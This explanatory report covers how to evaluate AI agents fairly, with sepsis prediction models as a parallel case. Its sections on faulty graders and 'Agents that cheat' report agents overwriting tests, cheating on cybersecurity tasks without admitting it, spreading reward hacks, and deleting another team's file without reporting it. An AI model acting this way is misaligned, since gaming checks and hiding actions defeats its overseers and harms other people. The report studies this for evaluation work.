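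The simple judge's accuracy reached 90.9%. Across 25 comparisons (five rival judges, each with five models), it was significantly more accurate in 15 and never significantly less accurate. With GPT-5-mini, it was about as accurate as its closest rival (90.8% versus 90.6%) but used 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900. (Tokens are the word fragments that providers count to measure and charge for text.) Wang and colleagues designed the simple judge for these data and left out one stage of the closest rival, so that rival may have been at a disadvantage.

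### Repeated sampling against code evolution

Code evolution is a more elaborate way to use many attempts. A language model writes programs, the system scores them, and the model rewrites and combines the promising ones over many rounds. The method suits problems where a computer can score any answer, such as packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two simple baselines at equal budgets. The first samples many programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The second works in batches, showing the model a random selection of the earlier programs that ran and prompting it for new ones. The last two columns show how many times each baseline matched or beat code evolution.

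| Task | Budget per problem | Elaborate system | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The batch method was about as good as the elaborate systems. It may not be better, because winning six out of nine or ten comparisons could easily be luck, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem. Independent sampling clearly lost to AIDE, so the simplest baseline wasn't always enough. AlphaEvolve, a closed Google system, beat the batch method on five of the nine mathematical problems, but probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

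How researchers set up a problem sometimes mattered more than how they searched for an answer. On one problem, all the methods improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better) with a $20 budget. After the researchers reformulated the problem, all the methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget.

In a fourth test, the systems designed agent scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition. The searches chose scaffolds that had scored well on a small set of questions, partly by luck, and their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. The accuracy of a simple majority vote fell by about 5%, and the vote beat every chosen scaffold. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising candidates before choosing, they found one about as good as a vote over ten answers.

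### Coding agents with one tool

Fixing a bug in a large codebase seems to need more than repeated sampling, because the agent has to find the relevant files, edit them and run tests. But a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, does this with a command line as its only tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, alongside those of the model vendors' own scaffolds:

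| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Vendor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The richer scaffold helped the older models considerably, but the gap was smaller for the newest. This is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only three models, and the results come from different teams that may have used different settings.

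Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They tested three models on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in two scaffolds with extra tools for reading, searching and editing files. Every run had the same 50-minute limit.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

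For all three models, the minimal scaffold did about as well as the better of the other two. Inkling did much worse in Pi, despite the extra tools. But scores were so close to 100% that a better scaffold had little room to show an advantage. The minimal scaffold also didn't always use the fewest tokens. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

Scaffolds sometimes make a bigger difference. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with three models on the same tasks and under the same time limits, and found that success rates and costs varied substantially. A buyer may also want features that these benchmarks don't reward. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, points out that much of the engineering effort in commercial scaffolds goes into preventing destructive actions, recovering from errors and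 controlling costs.

### One agent or several

Some developers have several agents divide up a task, debate it or check each other's work. Each extra agent uses more tokens, so several agents may beat a single agent just because they use more tokens in total.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well on an equal budget. Let C be everything the single agent can see, Y the right answer, and M the messages that a team of agents writes from C. Writing the messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any:

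I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that sees C could write the same messages itself and then answer from them, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's. But real models don't make perfect use of what they see. One may overlook a fact in a long file that a second agent would find if given only the relevant page. The argument also assumes that the agents work only from C. If each agent searches a different source, their messages can contain facts that C lacks.

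Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out this argument and tested it on questions that require combining several facts. They gave a single agent and five team designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team design |
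|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Teams clearly beat a single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Particular models and conditions were exceptions. On the harder questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with a debate between agents and 41.9% alone. A team that worked in sequence also beat a single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input with random tokens.

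Other studies had similar results. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons of agent teams with a single agent that was given repeated samples or a matching budget. Teams were about four points less accurate on average, but only about one point less accurate in the comparisons that controlled thinking tokens or the number of rounds. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent each solved 73.9% of 134 simulated household tasks, even though the team was given two to three times as much computing.

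Teams of agents can beat a single agent by a wide margin when a task splits into separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five designs with the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, because its members could look into different sources at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. The coordinated team had much higher overheads, so it may have used more resources than the single agent despite the equal step limit.

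The best design can also depend on the size of the budget. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes code and proofs that the code is correct. Up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls, giving the team more calls worked better than starting a second copy of it. For an agent working in sequence, this held up to about 22 calls. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four other agent systems with up to 100 million tokens. They kept improving, but at the largest budgets they gained less from extra tokens than plain independent sampling would have. A developer should therefore compare designs at several budgets, including the one customers will use.

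### What has to be equal

To claim that an agent's design is better, a team has to give the baseline the same resources:

| Resource | Unfair advantage for the agent | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent runs on a newer model. | Use the same version and settings for both. |
| Attempts | The agent retries, while the baseline answers once. | Allow the same number of tries with the same test. |
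| Tokens or money | The agent spends $1 per task and the baseline 10 cents. | Let the baseline spend $1 too, or test both at several budgets. |
| Tools | Only the agent can run code or search files. | Give both the same tools, unless the tools are what the team is testing. |
| Information | Only the agent's prompt contains expert hints. | Give both the same hints, examples and documents. |
| Tuning effort | The agent gets three months of work and the baseline an afternoon. | Spend similar effort on both, using practice tasks. |

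A buyer choosing between two finished products needs to know what each would achieve in use and at what cost, and doesn't need to equalise their budgets.

Small differences in the information an agent receives can have large effects. Gideoni and colleagues report that ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. In a more serious case, Kapoor and colleagues had to remove an airline customer-service agent from their leaderboard because its prompt included tasks from the benchmark.

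The token count for a multi-agent system should be a single total across all its agents, as in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026). *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also counts the tokens that agents read, since writing and reading a message both cost money.

An agent and a baseline with the same budget may not use the same amount of it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. Using more may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent that is making progress may keep going. Still, a team should report how much each method used as well as its limit.

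Scaffolds may also count tokens differently. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same models in three scaffolds and found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. Goose, the scaffold with the lowest count, apparently used only about 750 tokens per step, which is very few because agents normally re-read their instructions and earlier steps each time. They list differences in counting among the likely causes of the gap. The amount on the provider's bill would be a safer measure.

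### Separating the model from the scaffold

If a company changes its model and its scaffold at the same time, it can find out which one helped by testing all four combinations. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 53% |
| New model | 60% | 64% |

The new product is 14 points better than the old one, but only three or four of those points come from the new scaffold, and the rest come from the new model.

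Published comparisons often omit some combinations of model and scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper illustrates the effect of scaffolds with two web-browsing agents that differed ninefold in cost but only two points in accuracy. The cheaper agent ran on GPT-5 and the other on Claude Sonnet 4, so the model may account for much of the difference in cost.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when two models run in the same scaffold, their scores show only which is better in that scaffold.

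Some researchers calculate how much of the variation in results comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. These shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds they compare. Among the six smartphone judges, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the choice of method explained 11% and the choice of model 49%. Shares calculated with bad scaffolds included are therefore little help to someone choosing between two good ones.

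### Checking whether the gap could be chance

Suppose an agent solves 62% of 500 tasks and the baseline solves 58%. If the two ran on separate samples of 500 tasks, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 500) = 0.061

The agent therefore leads by 4 points, give or take about 6, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in the baseline's favour to 10 in the agent's.

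If both ran on the same 500 tasks, the team can compare them task by task:

| | Baseline solved it | Baseline failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent solved it | 260 | 50 | 310 |
| Agent failed | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

Only the 80 tasks on which the results differed help to show which is better. The agent won 50 of these and lost 30. With W wins, L losses and n tasks, the margin is:

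1.96 × √(W + L − (W − L)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 1.96 × √(80 − 0.8) ÷ 500 = 0.035

The lead is now 4 points, give or take 3.5, so it is probably real but could be tiny. Pairing helps because it removes the luck of one method getting an easier set of tasks. It helps less when the two methods succeed on different tasks. With 120 wins and 100 losses, the lead would still be 4 points, but the margin of error would be 5.8 points.

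Dan and colleagues published how many tasks each model solved in one scaffold but not the other. Inkling solved 64 only in mini-SWE-agent and 27 only in Pi, which gives mini-SWE-agent a lead of 5.8 points, with a likely range of 2.9 to 8.6. For GLM-5.3 the counts were 15 and 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Small tests leave much more doubt. Vats and Golev's largest gap in success rates was 8 points on 50 tasks, with a likely range of 0 to 18.

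Running the same 100 tasks five times gives a better estimate of how an agent does on those tasks, but it isn't equivalent to running 500 different ones. The margin of error also doesn't account for other problems, such as a faulty grader or an agent tuned on the test tasks.

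## Defining success and scoring it

Even with equal budgets and plenty of tasks, two evaluators can run the same system on the same cases and reach opposite conclusions because they define success differently, count different things or use different graders.

### Three definitions of sepsis

In 2024, the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently, scoring live patients without showing staff the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares the scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three accepted definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had also used to train the model. SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a public health definition based on sustained antibiotic treatment alongside failing organs.

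| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use alert thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but alerts were correct more often under Sepsis-3, largely because more than twice as many visits met that definition. A developer could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or a PPV of 11.4%, but the two figures are about different sets of patients.

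The choice of patients affected the AUROC even more than the definition of sepsis did. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis under Sepsis-3. A model can easily tell most of these patients from the very sick. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. An agent's success rate similarly depends on how many of the test requests are easy.

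A standard definition can also put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A typical warning, 3.4 hours before the patient meets the definition, would come more than three hours after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

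Eight cases is a small sample, and a clinician reading a case description may suspect sepsis sooner than one on a busy ward. The Michigan clinicians' typical head start was much shorter, at 55 minutes, though it was defined differently. A hospital would therefore do better to measure warning time against the time when its own staff act.

Customer service agents have the same problem with the word "resolved". Suppose an agent and an older chatbot each handle 1,000 requests:

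| Definition of a resolved request | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The customer did not ask for a person | 700 | 600 |
| The customer also did not come back within a week | 600 | 560 |
| The customer also got the correct answer | 540 | 550 |

The agent leads by 10 points under the loosest definition of success and trails by one point under the strictest. As with the baseline, the company should choose the definition in advance, based on what it wants for its customers. It can still publish results under the others.

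### Counting patients or counting alerts

Epic's model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so an evaluator has to decide whether to judge the model once per patient or at every prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 both ways, using silent scores from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, 1,049 of which involved sepsis.

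The study judged the model by patient, using one score from each hospitalisation, and by prediction, checking every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis beginning in the next eight hours. It then repeated the hourly test with each alert silencing later ones for eight hours, because many hospitals let staff mute repeat alerts.

| Method | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
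| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| By prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| By prediction, with repeat alerts muted | 0.53 | not reported | not reported |

The same model looks excellent by the first method and close to useless by the last. To see how the first method favours it, consider a patient who develops sepsis 60 hours after arriving:

1. The evaluator looks up when sepsis began and keeps only the scores from the eight hours before. Staff on the ward could not have known which hours those were.
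2. Those eight hours contain about 32 scores, and the evaluator keeps the highest. A single high score counts as a success even if the other 31 were low.
3. The evaluator discards all earlier scores. If the alert also went off at hours 5, 20 and 35, those three false alarms disappear from the results.
4. For a patient without sepsis, the evaluator keeps the highest score from the whole stay. Half of these stays lasted less than 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If it raised several, they count as one.

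Even a model that produced random numbers could look useful under these rules. Suppose each score has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, whoever the patient is. The chance that at least one score crosses it would be 48% for a patient with sepsis who is scored 32 times, but only 32% for a patient without sepsis who is scored 19 times. The random model would therefore flag patients with sepsis about one and a half times as often as the others. The real effect is smaller, because successive scores for one patient tend to be similar, and some patients develop sepsis before they have been in hospital for eight hours.

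Muting lowers the AUROC further because patients who will develop sepsis often set off false alarms early. If an alert at hour 5 silences the system until hour 13 and sepsis begins at hour 14, staff get at most an hour's warning, even if the model's score was high from hour 8.

The hourly test is also harder for a reason unrelated to bias. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so the model got no credit for any tendency to give higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. They also used Epic's general model without retraining it on local patients. At Mass General Brigham, which had retrained it, judging by prediction lowered the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.84.

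Taking each patient's highest score can also make a model look worse when patients without sepsis have longer records. This may have happened in the Michigan test that stopped at the clinicians' first order. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, where the records of patients without sepsis tended to be longer than the other patients' records before sepsis. Shortening the records of patients without sepsis so that both groups had similar amounts of time raised the AUROC by 0.08.

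A hospital can count by patient to learn how many septic patients would get any warning, but it has to count alerts to estimate the work they create. In Berlin, with a threshold that caught 80% of cases, the model raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeats for four hours reduced this to about three a day.

### Succeeding once or every time

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so its score also depends on how an evaluator combines several runs. One measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds. Another, written pass^k, counts it only if all k succeed. If each run has an independent chance p of success, the two are:

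pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With eight runs, the two measures give very different results:

| Success rate per run | At least one of eight succeeds | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a less than even chance of completing all eight jobs a customer gives it. Raising its success rate to 99% barely changes pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, but more than doubles pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed.

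Runs of the same task are rarely independent, so an evaluator should measure pass^k directly. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average is 90%, but if each task is run eight times, it would pass all eight runs on about 58% of tasks. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 90% on both measures, and staff could learn which requests not to give it.

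The first measure suits tasks where a good attempt can be reliably identified, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The second suits tasks where every attempt has consequences. For example, a bank can't let an agent make a transfer eight times and keep the best one.

### Agents that earn credit for doing nothing

A benchmark's grader can credit an agent for work it hasn't done. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o,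 then a leading model, scored 35%.

The do-nothing agent also gives the same result every time, so it scores 38% on both pass@k and pass^k for any number of runs. It would look unusually reliable on pass^k.

Evaluators can't fix the problem by subtracting 38 points from every agent's score. On 100 such tasks, one agent might refuse all 38 forbidden requests and complete 12 of the other 62, while a second refuses 20 and completes 30. Both score 50%, but the first can barely do the job, and the second breaks the airline's rules nearly half the time when a customer asks it to. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show the difference.

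The researchers turned what they learned into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It is for checking whether an agent can pass a task only if it has the skill in question, whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults of the first kind, seven had faults of the second kind, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

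Faulty graders can also make agents look worse. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Developers may have fixed these faults since 2025, but a company that writes its own tests can easily make the same mistakes.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

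SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues from the last section, counts an issue as fixed if the agent's code passes certain tests. The people who maintain a project expect more before they accept a change. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

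METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflected differences in taste. METR therefore divided each approval rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The agents' success rates averaged 24 points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

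Some changes were rejected only for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to fix the original problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents. But a gap can still arise wherever tests check only part of what maintainers want.

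Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues.

Newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept the code. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built one called FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of requirements, such as following the project's conventions and leaving other features intact (Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*).

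Acceptance by a person doesn't prove that code works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers had accepted, 18 delivered the promised gain when researchers measured it, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. For 17 of 28 accepted changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slower code, so passing them was no evidence of a speedup. Checking a claim about speed requires timing the program before and after the change.

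### Agents that cheat

An agent cheats when it passes the grader in a way that the task's rules forbid or its designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer online or editing the test. As with label leakage in the sepsis model, the score rises without any gain in the skill it is supposed to measure. This is a particular problem when comparing agents with simple baselines, because a regression or a single model call has no tools for looking up answers, so cheating raises only the agent's score. If an agent passes 70% of tasks but cheated on 15% of those passes, it passed only 59.5% of tasks without cheating, slightly below a baseline that scores 60%.

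Cheating can greatly inflate success rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 transcripts of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed about 42% of the time on average, but only about 26% of the time without cheating. Explicitly telling models not to cheat reduced cheating a lot, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after being told not to.

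Sometimes the treatment of cheating determines the whole result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
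| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a reliable measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes most of the evidence about long tasks. For a company deciding whether to use an agent, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because a faked result leaves the work undone.

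Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. A grader that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

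A low rate in these scenarios does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere, because cheating depends partly on the task and the instructions, and can also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

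Agents that share a record are not independent tests of a system, because one agent's early cheating can spread to the rest. An evaluator who wants separate measurements should clear the record between runs. If the finished product lets agents share their work, the evaluator should also test it with sharing allowed.

### How to check the grader

The easiest check is to run a do-nothing agent through the whole test. If it scores above zero, the evaluator should find out which tasks it passed and report those separately. The evaluator should also try other simple cheats, such as an agent that replies with everything in the database. On τ-bench, where a few tasks were graded only on whether the reply contained the right text, doing this raised a do-nothing agent's score to 40%. The evaluator should also submit a known correct solution to every task. If a correct solution fails, the task's test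 or environment is broken, as with the Chrome tasks in OSWorld.

Someone also has to read transcripts, the records of what the agent did at each step. A random sample of successful runs is the best place to look for cheating. If the agent cheated in 5% of its successes, a reader who checks 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one case. If the reader finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. Failed runs are also worth sampling, because they may reveal tests that reject good work.

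When there are thousands of runs to check, a language model can search the transcripts for suspicious steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one as a monitor, alongside manual review. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked this way tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, and that the true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning was not enough to detect cheating.

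Asking the agent is even less reliable. The models AISI questioned did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A grader should therefore check what happened and ignore the agent's account of it. If an agent says it refunded a customer $40, the grader should look in the payment system for one $40 refund to the right account. It should also check that nothing else changed, which would have caught the agent that deleted another team's file.

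Some work, such as a letter to a customer, leaves no record that a program can check, so a person or a language model has to judge it. The judge should not know which system produced each letter, but its mistakes may still favour one system. Suppose the agent and the baseline both write a correct letter 60% of the time, and the judge approves every correct letter. If the judge also approves 20% of the agent's wrong letters, because they are fluent, but only 5% of the baseline's clumsier wrong letters, the agent will score 68% and the baseline 62%. An expert can detect this bias by regrading a sample of letters from both systems and counting the judge's errors separately for each system.

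## Testing at sites that had no part in development

Even a fair comparison with a sound grader shows only how the tool and the baseline performed at the site where it took place. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 at one American health system and 0.92 at another, so either result alone would have been a poor guide to the other. A developer who claims that a tool will beat a baseline at other sites has to test both there.

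### How to run an outside test

Suppose a company has built an agent that handles IT help requests. It used one bank's requests to write and refine the agent, and now wants to sell it to other organisations. An outside test would go as follows:

1. Freeze the agent. The company records the model version, prompts, tools, stored documents and spending limit, and changes none of them until the test ends. It also decides in advance what counts as installation. Connecting the agent to a customer's ticket system is installation, but rewriting a prompt after reading that customer's first 50 tickets is tuning.
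2. Define where the agent should work, such as organisations with 200 to 5,000 staff that use one of two common ticket systems. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, argue that each kind of site where people will use a model needs its own test.
3. Choose sites that differ in ways likely to matter, such as industry, language and the share of requests that are simple password resets. Drawing them at random from a list of possible customers is safer than asking for volunteers, who may already like the product.
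4. Run the same baseline at every site, on the same requests. If the only baseline is usual practice, the agent may look better at one site just because the help desk there is worse. Adding a fixed baseline, such as a single model call, makes it possible to tell.
5. Report the result at every site, including the bad ones, and how much the results vary.
6. Only then adapt the agent to each site, give the baseline the same chance to adapt, and test both again on new requests. If the company tunes first, nobody learns how the agent works for a customer who doesn't tune it.

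An average over several sites can hide how uncertain the result is for the next one. Suppose the agent beats a single model call by 12, 9, 7 and 3 percentage points at four sites and loses by 1 point at a fifth. The average gain is 6 points and the standard deviation, s, is 5.1. A rough 95% range for the gain at another similar site is:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of sites, and t comes from a standard statistical table (2.78 for five sites). The range is 6 ± 15.5, so the next customer could plausibly gain 21 points or lose 9. Testing thousands more requests at the same five sites would barely narrow the range if the sites really differ.

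Each site still needs enough cases. For risk models, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. A hospital where 2% of admissions involve sepsis would need 5,000 to 10,000 admissions.

### Later data, other places and other settings

"New data" can mean several things, and a good result supports a different claim in each case:

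| Source of the new data | Clinical example | Agent example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same site, later | This year's patients at the hospital that supplied the training data | The same bank's requests from the next quarter | The tool still works where its developer built it |
| Another place of the same kind | A similar hospital in another city | Another bank | The tool can work at similar sites |
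| Another kind of setting | Children, for a model built on adults | A university help desk | The tool can work outside its original setting |

Many developers instead hold back a random part of their own data. This test is weaker than all three, because the held-back cases come from the same people, period and software as the rest. Collins and colleagues also warn that a developer can keep splitting the data in different ways until the result looks good.

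A developer with data from several sites can get a better test by building the model on all the sites but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every site. One team did this for a British model for patients with COVID-19, using data from 74,944 patients in nine regions. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region, which is good evidence that the method works across the country.

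A computer can leave out the ninth region by fitting the regression again without it. Leaving out a company is harder with an agent if people write its prompts, because an engineer who has read that company's tickets can't forget them. The team would have to set one company's tickets aside from the start.

### Version 2 of the sepsis model at four health systems

Wong and colleagues ran the most useful outside test of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025, and used the same definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3) everywhere. At each health system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of cases and compared the results:

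| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 (calculated) | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

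Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own. Unlike the outside results for version 1, these outside results were generally close to Epic's, but only Oregon's fell within the range. Staff at Michigan would have had to check more than three times as many patients per 1,000 as staff at MetroHealth.

No single threshold would suit all four sites. A threshold of 14 at Emory would catch more than 60% of cases but cause many more false alarms. To find its threshold, a hospital has to score its own past patients. It can't work the threshold out from how common sepsis is, since MetroHealth had the least sepsis and one of the highest thresholds. The threshold that catches 60% of cases is the score that 60% of septic patients reach. It may be higher at Emory and MetroHealth because septic patients there stand out more from other patients, which would also explain the higher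 AUROCs.

The 60% also leaves out some patients with sepsis. In the first hour, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Part of this gap depends on how quickly a hospital takes and analyses blood, and changing the model would not fix that part.

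Version 2 relied much less than version 1 on what clinicians had already done. When the study counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

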